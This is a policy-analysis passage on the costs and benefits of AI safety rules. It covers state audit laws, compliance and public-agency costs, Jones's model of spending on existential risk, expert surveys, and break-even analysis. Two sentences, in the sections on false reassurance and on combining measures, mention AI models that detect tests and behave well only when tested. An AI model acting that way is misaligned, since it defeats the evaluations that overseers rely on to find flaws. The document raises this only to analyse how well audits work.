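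Overlapping state laws can multiply compliance work. California became the third state, after Connecticut and Virginia, to set up a framework for officially recognised AI auditors, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). Another new California law requires separate child-safety audits of companion chatbots. The extra work depends on how much of one audit a company can reuse for the others. Suppose five states each require an audit that takes 500 hours of staff time. If 80 percent of the first audit carries over to each of the others, the total is 900 hours, but if nothing carries over, it is 2,500. The three state frontier laws are similar enough to be closer to the first case. A single federal law would remove the repetition, but states could no longer try different rules and compare the results.

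### Staff time, secrets and false reassurance

Compliance estimates value an hour of work at the worker's wage. This is reasonable for lawyers, because a company can hire more of them, but it undervalues safety researchers' time if they are scarce. If a researcher earns $100 an hour and would otherwise have prevented $1,000 of expected harm in that time, the wage is only a tenth of what the paperwork costs society. If a laboratory's 50 safety researchers did all 2,810 hours of work in the highest RAISE Act estimate, they would lose almost 3 percent of their time. But nobody has published timesheets showing who does this work, and a mandate may also lead a company to hire more safety staff.

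Audits and reports also give outsiders access to confidential information, which a competitor or hostile government could steal. To use invented figures, a one-in-1,000 chance of a leak that costs $2 billion is an expected loss of $2 million. If five organisations held copies at the same risk, the expected loss would be about $10 million. To limit this danger, the 2025 version of AB 1018 let developers black out trade secrets in documents they gave to customers, provided they disclosed that they had done so. The attorney general could demand the full assessment, but the public could not obtain it through a records request, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 1018* (2025). Such limits protect the company but make the measure less effective, since fewer people can check the findings.

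False reassurance works against the safety benefit. Customers, investors and officials may become less careful once a model has passed an audit, even a weak one. In *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations?*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, MichaelDickens (2026) warns that requiring companies to follow their published safety frameworks may lead them to weaken those frameworks, and that tests stop working when a model can detect them.

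Suppose an audit removes 21 percent of a danger, leaving 79 percent. If people then take fewer precautions and the remaining danger rises by a tenth, 87 percent of the original danger is left, and the audit has removed only 13 percent. A rise of 27 percent would cancel the benefit. How people respond is unknown. They might have trusted the company's assurances anyway, in which case the audit adds no complacency. Auditors can reduce the problem by stating clearly what they did not test.

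### What public bodies would pay

Government agencies use AI too, so a law may impose costs on them as users as well as enforcers. AB 1018 would have required developers to assess automated systems used for important decisions, such as hiring, housing and health care, and to submit to outside audits from 2030. Organisations using these systems would have had to notify people, correct errors and hear appeals. The table lists what public bodies expected the 2025 version to cost them. The courts' figure comes from the Judicial Council and the others from the Senate analysis.

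| Public body | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| UC Health, the University of California's health system | $42 million one-time and about $24 million ongoing |
| Courts | $200–300 million a year |
| Local agencies | Possibly hundreds of millions a year |
| Health and Human Services Agency | From the low millions to the low tens of millions a year |
| State Water Board | Probably millions a year |
| State Controller's Office, if it adopted such systems | About $1.4 million a year for two years, then $761,000 a year |
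| Civil Rights Department | $2.2 million in the first year, then $2.1 million a year |
| Department of Justice | Up to $2.5 million |

Opponents used these figures in their campaign. A leaflet from CalChamber (2025), the state's chamber of commerce, put the cost at nearly $80 million for UC Health, the Controller and the two enforcement departments. The estimates approach that total only if one adds UC Health's one-time spending to its ongoing costs and includes several years of spending by other agencies, so the total is neither an annual cost nor a long-run one. UC Health alone would spend $258 million over ten years, before discounting, if its ongoing costs are annual and begin in the second year.

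The courts' alternative was to do the work by hand, which the Judicial Council estimated would cost between $120 million and more than $200 million a year. If that is cheaper than complying, it limits how much the rule would add to the courts' budget. That limit leaves out the harm to defendants, who the council said would wait longer in jail for bail decisions. State law also requires courts to use some of the tools, so they could not drop all of them.

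Other evidence suggests that the estimates were too high. CalMatters (2025) reported that California's technology department had found no state agency using a high-risk automated system, although earlier evidence contradicted this. The bill's author, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said the projected costs surprised her. Part of the disagreement probably comes from the bill's definition of an automated system. The Water Board's estimate of millions of dollars reflected its fear that the bill would cover Excel workbooks. The text of 28 August 2026, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1018*, excludes spreadsheets. Amendments that month also removed the impact assessments and third-party audits, according to OCBC's *Automated decision systems legislation reactivated* (2026), so the 2025 estimates no longer describe the bill. On 1 September, the day after the legislative session ended, GovBuddy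 still listed the bill as waiting for a Senate vote.

Estimates for private companies have a different problem. Rinehart (2025), in *The Hidden Price Tag of California’s AI Oversight Bill*, used four language models to estimate that most affected firms would pay $2 million to $6 million over ten years, with a maximum of $8.3 million. But the highest first-year cost he reports is $132,000. Even if every year cost twice that, the ten-year total would be $2.6 million, so he has probably repeated the double counting in his earlier work on California's privacy rules. The error would also affect his argument about indirect costs. He suggests that a community bank might abandon automated credit scoring, and lend to fewer people, to avoid spending $3 million on compliance, which is plausible but would be much less so if compliance cost $300,000.

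### Do weak rules lead to stronger ones?

A law can also change which laws come later. MichaelDickens, who wants a global ban on superintelligent AI until someone can prove it safe, thinks modest rules are useful mainly because they can lead to stricter ones. They can create the monitoring that a stricter law would need, reveal alarming behaviour and make politicians more comfortable with regulation. But they can also make stricter laws less likely if politicians decide that the existing rules are enough, and campaigning for modest rules takes time away from stronger proposals.

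He found little evidence to settle the matter. The most rigorous research he found was a 1983 review of the "foot-in-the-door" effect, in which people who agree to a small request become more likely to agree to a large one. Its results were mixed, and some showed the opposite effect. Recent laws fit both accounts. Illinois added an audit requirement to the template from California and New York, but AB 1018 lost its audit requirements before any version became law. Growing public concern could also have produced both the early laws and the later ones.

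The political effect may still be larger than the direct one. If a stronger law would bring a net benefit of $1 billion, a weak law that raised or lowered its chances of passing by two percentage points would produce an expected gain or loss of $20 million. The signs reverse if the stronger law would do more harm than good. Since the evidence does not show whether the weak law helps or hurts the stronger one's chances, an analyst can report the range but has no good reason to count it only as a cost or only as a benefit.

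### Benefits that the estimates also omit

Measures aimed at catastrophes may also prevent ordinary failures. An auditor looking for dangerous behaviour might find a bug that exposes customers' data. Suppose a developer has 100 ordinary incidents a year that cost $200,000 each. Preventing 5 percent of them would save $1 million, which would cover the $815,000 of staff time in the RAISE Act example even if the measures prevented no catastrophe. The incident figures are invented, but companies could check them against their own records.

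Customer trust can also benefit society when it leads people to use a helpful product they had avoided. A company that wins customers from an unaudited rival, by contrast, gains mostly at the rival's expense. If audits persuaded 100,000 hesitant people to use chatbots, and each valued access at the median of about $11 a month, the gain would be roughly $13 million a year. But if a product is less safe than its audit suggests, customers' trust in it is misplaced.

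Insurance might also become easier to obtain, because independent reports give insurers a better idea of the risk. In the filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic warned that its liabilities might exceed its insurance (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*) and that "no single insurer" might be able to cover an AI catastrophe (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic IPO*). An audit alone would not make that loss insurable. If a premium falls because accidents have become less likely, the estimate of avoided accidents already includes the saving, so analysts should not count it again.

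AB 1018 would have helped individuals more directly by letting them correct mistakes in decisions about them. CalMatters gives the example of automated systems that wrongly stop people from receiving unemployment benefits. The agencies' estimates included the cost of handling appeals but not the value of the benefits people would recover.

### When is a cost modest?

Whether a cost is modest depends on what it is compared with. The highest estimate of the RAISE Act's first-year compliance cost is $2.8 million, at $1,000 an hour. Anthropic took in that much revenue about every 45 minutes in the first half of 2026, when its revenue totaled $16.3 billion. That cost is also tiny beside the company's reported net loss of $80.7 billion, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*. For a decision about the law, the most useful comparison is with the harm it is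 likely to prevent.

Who pays also matters. The $152.5 million cost of delay in the earlier example is about $1.33 for each of 115 million chatbot users, an amount most would never notice. UC Health's $24 million would come from a hospital system's budget, where it could displace patient care. A sum that is trivial for a frontier developer can be enough to make a university withdraw a useful tool.

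Finally, a cost is easier to accept if repealing the rule ends it. A legislature can stop audit fees by repealing the audit requirement, but it cannot recover a stolen secret or quickly revive a line of research that companies abandoned. Repealing a rule can also be easier than amending it. University of Exeter's *EU's AI "guardrails" cannot absorb rapid changes in technology, study warns* describes research that found the EU's AI rules difficult to change but not to remove. A law that lets regulators update its technical requirements, as Bryan and Teodoridis recommend, reduces the risk of having to choose between an outdated rule and no rule.

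## How can an unmeasured safety benefit be put into numbers?

An analyst who cannot measure a safety benefit directly can break it into smaller quantities, estimate each one and multiply them:

expected benefit = probability of the harm × share of cases the measure could reach × chance that it detects the problem × chance that someone acts successfully × loss avoided

The first four terms together give the fall in the probability of an accident, and the last term gives the value of that fall. The table applies this to an annual audit, using invented figures. Its last column shows the benefit when one link is set to the lowest or highest value in its range and the others stay at their central values.

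| Link | Central value | Range | Annual benefit across the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the accident in a year | 1% | 0.01–5% | $10,500–5.3 million |
| Share of dangerous flaws within the audit's scope | 50% | 30–80% | $630,000–1.7 million |
| Chance that the auditor detects such a flaw | 60% | 30–90% | $525,000–1.6 million |
| Chance that someone acts and the remedy works | 35% | 10–70% | $300,000–2.1 million |
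| Loss from the accident | $1 billion | $0.5–10 billion | $525,000–10.5 million |

At the central values, the audit is worth 1% × 50% × 60% × 35% × $1 billion = $1.05 million a year. Most of the uncertainty comes from the accident's probability, whose highest value is 500 times its lowest. A legislator can do little about that probability but can influence how well the audit works. Perfect detection would raise the benefit to $1.75 million, while a response that always succeeded would raise it to $3 million. In this example, making sure that someone acts on a bad report is more useful than hiring better auditors.

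An average detection rate can overstate an audit's benefit if the worst flaws are also the hardest to find. Suppose the auditor detects 90 percent of obvious flaws and 30 percent of subtle ones, and the two kinds are equally common. The average is 60 percent, as in the table. But if subtle flaws cause 90 percent of the losses, the audit detects the flaws that cause only 36 percent of the losses, and its benefit falls to $630,000.

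*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar chain for AI-assisted cyberattacks. It multiplies the number of attempts by the chance of success and the harm per success, then subtracts the harm attackers would do without AI. An attack usually has to pass through several stages, so its chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. A safeguard that halves the chance at any one stage therefore halves the overall chance of success. Safeguards do less when attackers have alternatives. If phishing works 30 percent of the time and exploiting a software flaw works 20 percent of the time, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 44 percent. Halving phishing's success rate lowers this only to 32 percent.

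Analysts know more about the size of some losses than about how much a safeguard would reduce them. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90 percent confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. They chose the success rates for illustration, and they say the evidence is weakest on how well restrictions on a model's release work. For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to propose any numerical threshold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also says many safeguards against biological misuse have not been thoroughly tested.

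### Why the benefits of several measures do not add up

Suppose an audit and a red-teaming exercise each catch half of all dangerous flaws. If they catch the same half, together they still catch only half. If each catches exactly what the other misses, they catch everything. If their misses are independent, both miss a flaw 0.5 × 0.5 = 25 percent of the time, so together they catch 75 percent. For two independent measures that catch shares a and b:

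combined share = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)

Adding up the benefits of separate measures can produce impossible results. If four measures each catch 30 percent of flaws, their sum is 120 percent, but if they were independent, together they would catch 76 percent.

Assuming independence probably overstates the combined benefit of AI tests. Auditors and red teams may use similar tests, and a model that can recognise one test and behave well may recognise the others too. Suppose an audit and a red team would each catch 50 percent of flaws alone, but the red team misses 80 percent of the flaws that the audit misses. Together they catch 60 percent, so adding the red team to the audit catches only another 10 percent of all flaws. Measures can also make each other more effective, for example when an incident report shows an auditor where to look.

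An analyst should therefore estimate what a new measure would add to those already in place. That amount depends on the order in which the measures are introduced, since in this example whichever came second would add only 10 percentage points. When a law introduces several measures at once, it is easier to estimate their combined benefit than each measure's share of it.

### How much should society spend in total?

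The economist Charles Jones started from the total risk instead of from individual measures. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, asks what share of its income a society should give up to reduce the chance that AI kills everyone. He models a typical person who has income y, spends x on safety and consumes the rest, c. At the end of a period of T years, there is a one-time probability of extinction, δ(x), which falls as safety spending rises. The person chooses x to maximise

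u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V, where c + x = y

Here u(c) is the satisfaction the person gets from consumption, V is the value of life after the period ends, and β discounts that value because it comes later. The person should keep spending until the last dollar costs as much in lost consumption as it gains in expected future life, which happens when u′(c) = −δ′(x)βV. If s is the share of income spent on safety, the condition becomes

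s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Jones estimates what share of income to spend on safety by multiplying the effectiveness of spending, the risk, and the value of life. Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when safety spending rises by 1 percent. The value of life is measured in years of consumption. Policymakers value a life at $10 million, or about 180 years of average US consumption at $56,000 a year. With an effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1 percent, both of which Jones considers cautious, the result is 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%, which suggests spending about 1.8 percent of income.

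Effectiveness changes as spending grows, so his full model also specifies how the risk responds:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

δ₀ is the risk without any spending, φ is the share of it that spending can remove, and α determines how quickly the risk falls as spending rises. In the baseline, the risk is 1 percent over ten years, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The best level of spending in the model is 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent.

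Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different values for the main assumptions. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, and it was at least 1 percent in 65.1 percent of the simulations. Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, puts 1 percent of GDP at more than $310 billion a year.

In 33.1 percent of the simulations, it was best to spend nothing. This happens in the model when

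ξ × T × willingness to pay < 1

where ξ is the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate, and willingness to pay is the value of eliminating all of the removable risk, measured in years of GDP. The baseline gives 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If the initial risk were 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent, the result would be 0.3, and spending nothing would be best. The same would be true if spending were only a fifth as effective, which would give 0.6.

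### A problem with the model's totals

The 15.8 percent figure is too high for the assumptions behind it. At $10 million per life, eliminating a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. GDP per person is about $85,000, so over ten years it would be worth paying at most about 12 percent of GDP a year to eliminate the whole risk. In Jones's baseline, people pay more than that to eliminate a third of it:

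- cost per person: 15.8% × $85,000 × 10 years ≈ $134,000
- benefit per person: 0.33% × $10 million ≈ $33,000

The likely cause is a mismatch in units. The model counts ten years of spending when it calculates the reduction in risk, but only one year when it calculates lost consumption. Counting all ten years of lost consumption removes T from the condition for spending nothing. The baseline then gives 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, so the best level of spending is zero.

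Large sums can still be justified if the risk is higher. With the cost corrected, the best level of spending would be 15.8 percent of GDP a year if the initial risk were 10 percent, and about 8 percent of GDP if it were 5 percent. Jones cites a survey of AI researchers whose median estimates of existential risk were 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. His simpler calculation has the same problem. Spreading the 1.8 percent over ten years gives 0.18 percent a year, or about $56 billion. With the correction, the simulations would also produce a lower average and more cases in which spending nothing is best.

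Even with the units corrected, the effectiveness figures are still assumptions. In Jones's simulations, spending a year's GDP eliminates anywhere from 0 to 99 percent of the removable risk, which covers almost every possibility. The model also treats all safety spending as the same, so it cannot show whether money is better spent on an audit or on safety research. A government could spend far too little overall and still waste money on a particular audit. A cheap audit could also be worthwhile even when the model's optimal total spending is zero, because the model assumes a smooth return on enormous sums and a few inexpensive measures might do much better.

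### What would the money buy?

In *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, questions whether safety spending can be separated from AI development. During the Covid-19 pandemic, which Jones uses as a comparison, the deaths and the costs of preventing them were fairly clear. Lashkari points out that it is less clear what investment in AI safety would involve, and that most proposals would also affect how companies develop AI. He adds that the framing of survey questions can bias experts' estimates of the risk. A calculation based on deaths would also miss a catastrophe that left people alive but concentrated political power or caused mass unemployment.

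In *i think we will be ok*, Gans goes further, arguing that the only known way to deal with the risk from superintelligent AI is to slow its progress dramatically. If so, most of the cost would be the lost benefits of better AI, and a safety budget would greatly understate the total. Gans may be too quick to dismiss cheaper measures, which could remove some of the risk without a dramatic slowdown. But a case for a slowdown based on Jones's model needs to include those lost benefits.

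Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, compares the model with government spending on asteroid defence. She estimates that the United States spent about $3 billion to reduce the chance of an asteroid wiping out its population over ten years by 0.0012 percentage points. With 340 million people, that implies a value of about $750,000 per life, a tenth of the $7.5 million that she takes as Jones's benchmark. This spending may understate how much people value their lives, because the public may find very small probabilities hard to judge and each country has an incentive to let others pay for protection that benefits everyone. Chevalier agrees that society should invest much more in reducing AI risk, but her comparison suggests that governments may not do so even when the calculation supports it.

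### Do future generations have to count?

Jones's baseline counts only people alive today. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, also argue that governments can justify spending much more to prevent catastrophes without placing any value on future generations. This matters because many people reject the idea that failing to create future lives is a great moral loss, while governments already use cost-benefit analysis to protect living people.

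They consider a ten-year US programme against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters that would cost less than $400 billion. They assume that it would reduce the chance of a catastrophe killing at least 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points. If such a catastrophe happened, each American would have at least a 5-in-9 chance of dying. The calculation is:

- lives saved: 0.1% × 5/9 × 330 million ≈ 181,500
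- value at $7 million per life: about $1.27 trillion
- value after discounting at 7 percent a year for ten years: $646 billion

Americans alive today would receive about 80 percent of this benefit, or $517 billion, still more than the cost. Shulman and Thornley also chose a low value per life and a high discount rate. They consider a reduction of 0.5 percentage points more realistic. With that reduction and more typical values for the other inputs, the benefits would exceed 20 times the cost.

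They defend the figure of 0.1 percentage points by asking readers to imagine many worlds that fit the present evidence. They think it plausible that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of those worlds. This makes the assumption easier to picture but provides no evidence for it. If the true figure were one in 2,000, the benefit would fall to $323 billion and the programme could cost more than it was worth.

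AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the roughly $320 billion in costs that Shulman and Thornley itemise, and most of the rest is for preventing pandemics. The case for pandemic spending is stronger because it can draw on past events. They cite an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have occurred about once a century. Reducing the annual risk from 1 to 0.8 percent would therefore be worth $32 billion a year. AI catastrophes have no comparable record. Shulman and Thornley make a good case that a government can justify heavy spending on prevention without valuing future generations, but their calculation doesn't show that any particular AI measure is worth its cost.

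### What do expert ratings measure?

Without a record of catastrophes to study, researchers often ask experts which measures would work. For *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) invited 303 experts and received complete answers from 76. The experts used a five-point scale, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", to rate whether each of 27 measures would effectively reduce four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes, harmful bias, and threats from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The table shows the lowest and highest agreement across the four risks.

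| Measure | Experts who agreed it would be effective |
|---|---|
| Reporting safety incidents and sharing security information | 70–91% |
| Risk assessments before release | 70–86% |
| Third-party audits before release | 62–87% |
| Outside assessment of how developers test their models | 63–83% |

Uuk and colleagues also asked each expert to choose the ten measures that would work best together, and almost two-thirds included third-party audits. Some experts favoured audits because outsiders might notice risks that a company would overlook. Others warned that standard tests were lacking and that independent auditors were hard to find.

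The percentages reflect agreement among experts, not the size of the reduction in risk. Suppose every expert believes that one measure would remove 2 percent of the risk, while half believe that a second would remove 60 percent and the other half believe it would do nothing. All of them could agree that the first measure is effective, but only half would agree that the second is, although the average estimate of its benefit is 30 percent. A ranking by agreement would put the much weaker measure first.

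Uuk and colleagues also told the experts to assume that the law required every measure, that companies carried it out properly and that a capable regulator supervised them. The ratings therefore leave out many of the ways a measure could fail in practice. If an audit could remove 20 percent of the risk under those conditions, but developers and regulators responded properly only a third of the time, it would remove less than 7 percent. Only 7.9 percent of respondents worked in industry, compared with 17.2 percent of those invited, so the results may also miss practical problems that companies would notice. The experts were not asked to weigh the measures against their costs.

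In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to estimate the probability that each of 24 kinds of AI risk would become catastrophic between late 2025 and late 2030. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see each other's reasoning and can revise their estimates over several rounds. The experts gave 18 of the risks at least a 10 percent chance of becoming catastrophic if companies and governments continued as usual. With "pragmatic mitigations", five risks remained above 10 percent and all 24 remained above 5 percent.

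Comparing the two scenarios roughly shows how much the experts expect mitigation to help, but not which measures would help. The estimates are also hard to combine. If, even with the mitigations, 24 independent risks each had a 5 percent chance of becoming catastrophic within five years, the chance of at least one catastrophe in that time would be 1 − 0.95²⁴, or about 71 percent. The categories overlap, so the combined chance could be much lower. Saeri and colleagues say their figures summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated to real-world frequencies.

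### Forecasts that name the safeguard

Conditional forecasts are more useful for estimating a measure's benefit because they predict how a risk would change if that measure were in place. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) used them in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* to study epidemics that people cause deliberately or accidentally. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises the answers of 46 experts in biosecurity and biology, who estimated the annual risk, as of 2028, of such an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people.

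| Scenario | Median estimate of annual risk |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders | 0.4% |

In the scenario with the more capable AI, the two safeguards together reduce the annual risk by 0.85 percentage points. At $10 million per life, an epidemic that killed 100,000 people would cost $1 trillion, so the reduction would be worth $8.5 billion a year. If there were only a 20 percent chance of AI becoming that capable, the expected benefit would be $1.7 billion a year. An analyst can compare these amounts directly with the cost of the safeguards, but can't do that with the percentage of experts who agree. The estimate still doesn't separate the effects of the two safeguards, and its accuracy depends on the experts' judgement.

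### How could anyone check the experts?

It would take too long to observe enough epidemics to check those forecasts, but researchers can ask the same people to predict something that will soon have a known answer. Parry, Williams and colleagues did this in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, with a randomised trial of whether AI helps novices with laboratory work. The trial gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three tasks related to reconstructing a virus. Some could use AI models and the internet, and others only the internet.

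The 77 forecasters included biosecurity experts, virologists and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions on many subjects). Their median prediction was that 27 percent of the novices with AI would complete all three tasks, but only 5.2 percent did. For the novices without AI, the median prediction was 12 percent and the actual figure was 6.6 percent. The virologists' median prediction for the AI group was 40 percent, compared with 16 percent for the superforecasters. One trial with such small groups of forecasters cannot establish that superforecasters are generally better, but the result is a good reason not to rely on subject specialists alone.

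Experts have also underestimated AI's progress. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, most experts in the earlier study expected AI to take until after 2030 to match a top team of virologists on a test about troubleshooting experiments, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. The forecasters in the trial, however, expected too much practical help from AI. After learning the trial's outcome, they lowered their median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. Both the test and the trial involved models less capable than those of late 2026.

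Officials could run similar checks on AI governance measures. Before the first Illinois audits in 2028, they could ask auditors, developers and superforecasters to predict how many serious flaws the audits will find and what share the developers will fix within 90 days. They could then give more weight to estimates from the people whose predictions come closest. This would improve estimates of how well audits find flaws and how often developers fix them, but it would reveal much less about the probability of a catastrophe.

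## How effective must a measure be to justify its cost?

When nobody knows how much a measure reduces a risk, analysts can use break-even analysis to calculate how large the reduction must be for the measure's benefits to equal its costs. Legislators can then judge whether a reduction of that size is believable. In *Challenges in assessing the impacts of regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, a Harvard Kennedy School paper, Gibson and Tang (2025) consider this method for AI rules because standard cost-benefit analysis is hard to apply when costs and benefits are very uncertain and the harm could be near-existential. They also consider real options, which keep later choices open, and the precautionary principle, which favours caution when probabilities are disputed.

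Setting the net benefit to zero in the earlier formula, (p₀ − p₁) × L − C, gives

required cut in annual probability = C / L

Dividing that by the starting probability gives the share of the risk that the measure must remove:

required share of the risk = C / (p₀ × L)

C is again the full cost, and it must cover the same period as the probability. Comparing one year's cost with a ten-year probability would make the measure look about ten times better than it is.

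### A worked example

Suppose, with invented figures, that a regime of audits and reports costs $200 million a year and aims to prevent a catastrophe that would cost $1 trillion. To break even, the regime must lower the annual probability of the catastrophe by 0.02 percentage points ($200 million divided by $1 trillion), which is equivalent to preventing one catastrophe every 5,000 years on average. If the starting probability is 0.1 percent a year, the regime must remove a fifth of the risk.

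Removing a fifth of the risk is an ambitious target but not an absurd one. The audit in the earlier example removed 10.5 percent of the risk under central assumptions and about 50 percent under the most favourable ones. In the Forecasting Research Institute's study of AI-enabled epidemics, the experts' median estimates implied that two safeguards together would remove 68 percent of the risk.

If legislators accept the 10.5 percent figure but doubt the starting probability, the analyst can instead solve for the probability that would justify the cost. It is about 0.19 percent a year, nearly twice the original assumption. If legislators accept both the 10.5 percent figure and the original probability, the regime is worth at most $105 million a year.

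Now suppose that the regime also causes $5 billion a year of forgone output because useful products arrive late or never. The full cost rises to $5.2 billion and the required cut in risk to 0.52 percentage points. That is more than five times the whole risk, so the regime would cost more than it saves even if it eliminated the risk entirely. The expected loss from the catastrophe is only $1 billion a year, so $800 million of forgone output would cancel the entire benefit of a perfect regime. In a $30 trillion economy, that is less than 0.003 percent of annual output.

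The table varies the loss and the starting risk. "Impossible" means that the measure would have to remove more than the whole risk.

| Full annual cost | Loss from the catastrophe | Required cut (percentage points) | Share of a 0.01% risk | Share of a 0.1% risk | Share of a 1% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 million | $100 billion | 0.2 | Impossible | Impossible | 20% |
| $200 million | $1 trillion | 0.02 | Impossible | 20% | 2% |
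| $200 million | $10 trillion | 0.002 | 20% | 2% | 0.2% |
| $5.2 billion | $100 billion | 5.2 | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible |
| $5.2 billion | $1 trillion | 0.52 | Impossible | Impossible | 52% |
| $5.2 billion | $10 trillion | 0.052 | Impossible | 52% | 5.2% |

The estimate of forgone output can decide the result, just as the starting risk can. An opponent can make any measure seem unjustified by assuming a large enough loss of output, so that estimate needs as much evidence as the estimate of the loss from a catastrophe.

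Even a cheap law may need to reduce risk substantially to justify its cost if the catastrophes it prevents are relatively small. On the earlier estimate, New York's RAISE Act would cost ten large developers about $8 million in total in the first year. To break even by preventing a catastrophe at the law's $1 billion threshold, it would have to lower the annual probability by 0.8 percentage points. If the risk were 1 percent, that would mean eliminating most of it. For a $100 billion catastrophe, a reduction of 0.008 percentage points would be enough.

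Preventing ordinary harms can be part of a measure's benefit. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Rules for Robots* argues that AI already creates risks, such as threats to data security, that are more immediate than the end-of-the-world scenarios that dominate media coverage. Preventing about 4 percent of the ordinary incidents in the earlier invented example would pay for New York's law. The $200 million regime would have to prevent every ordinary incident across ten developers of the kind in that example to cover its cost, so the case for it depends on preventing catastrophes.

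### How governments have used the method

US security agencies have long faced a similar problem, since they can estimate what a rule against terrorism costs but not how many attacks it prevents. According to *The Benefit-Cost Analysis of Security Focused Regulations*, such rules mostly did not undergo the benefit-cost analysis that other major federal regulations receive, partly because the probabilities were so poorly understood. Executive Order 12866, as quoted in the White House's *Circular A-4* (2023), requires agencies to determine that a rule's benefits "justify" its costs, while recognising that some benefits and costs are difficult to quantify. Agencies can use break-even analysis to argue openly that a rule meets this standard.

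In *Using Probabilistic Terrorism Risk Modeling For Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis*, LaTourrette and Willis (2007) estimated how effective a proposed border rule would have to be to justify its cost. The rule would require US citizens to show a passport or similar document when entering by land from neighbouring countries. Using an insurance-industry model that combined thousands of possible attacks, each weighted by its probability, they estimated the expected loss from terrorism in the United States at $2.7 billion to $5.2 billion a year, depending on how they valued deaths and injuries. To break even, the rule would have to prevent 7 to 13 percent of that loss, which implies a cost of about $360 million a year.

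If the expected loss were half as large, the required reduction would double to between 14 and 26 percent. The attack probabilities came from expert judgement, and the model left out losses that commercial insurers do not normally cover, such as damage to government property. Counting those losses would make the rule easier to justify. LaTourrette and Willis stress that the result is the reduction a regulation needs to achieve, not a prediction of what it will achieve, so someone still has to judge whether checking documents at land borders could cut the country's terrorism risk by a tenth.

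They measured the rule against the total risk because terrorists can switch to a different target or weapon. Malicious users of AI can likewise switch from a regulated developer's model to an unregulated one. If 40 percent of the risk that the regime removes reappears elsewhere, the regime must remove a third of the original risk to reduce the total by a fifth.

More recently, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) proposed requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents to it. Its *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) Reporting Requirements* (2024) estimated the cost to industry and government at $244.6 million a year. The agency considered a break-even analysis and asked the public for advice on it, but did not finish one. However, it suggested several figures for the loss from an incident, and these are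 enough to complete the calculation.

| Loss per incident | What the figure represents | Incidents the rule must prevent each year |
|---|---|---|
| $266,000 | Typical recorded incident | About 920 |
| $25 million | Average recorded incident | About 10 |
| $52 million | Larger than 95 percent of recorded incidents | 4.7 |
| $82 million | Median for business interruptions in a study of extreme losses | 3 |

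CISA leaned towards the $52 million figure because the rule covers only substantial incidents. The records contain just 96 incidents of at least that size in ten years, so preventing 4.7 a year would mean preventing about half of them, which sounds implausible for a reporting rule. Reporting only the number of incidents makes the rule look much harder to justify than reporting total losses, because some incidents cost far more than $52 million. The largest cost $12 billion. All 1,893 recorded incidents together cost about $47 billion, or $4.7 billion a year, and the rule would break even if it cut that total by about 5 percent. The required share would be lower still if the records miss many losses.

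Outside reviewers have treated break-even analysis as a minimum standard. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, called it "about as good as it can do" for an aircraft-security rule whose benefits nobody could measure. It criticised the Transportation Security Administration's analysis of airport body scanners for neither estimating how much the scanners reduced the chance of a successful attack nor including a break-even analysis.

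The method also helps interpret official estimates that show a net loss. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *UK Artificial Intelligence Regulation Impact Assessment* (2023) gave the government's preferred approach a net present value to society of minus £351.1 million. The approach could still be worthwhile if the benefits officials had not priced were worth at least £351.1 million. That is equivalent to avoiding about a third of the losses from one £1 billion accident over the whole period, after discounting.

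### When the assumed loss is enormous

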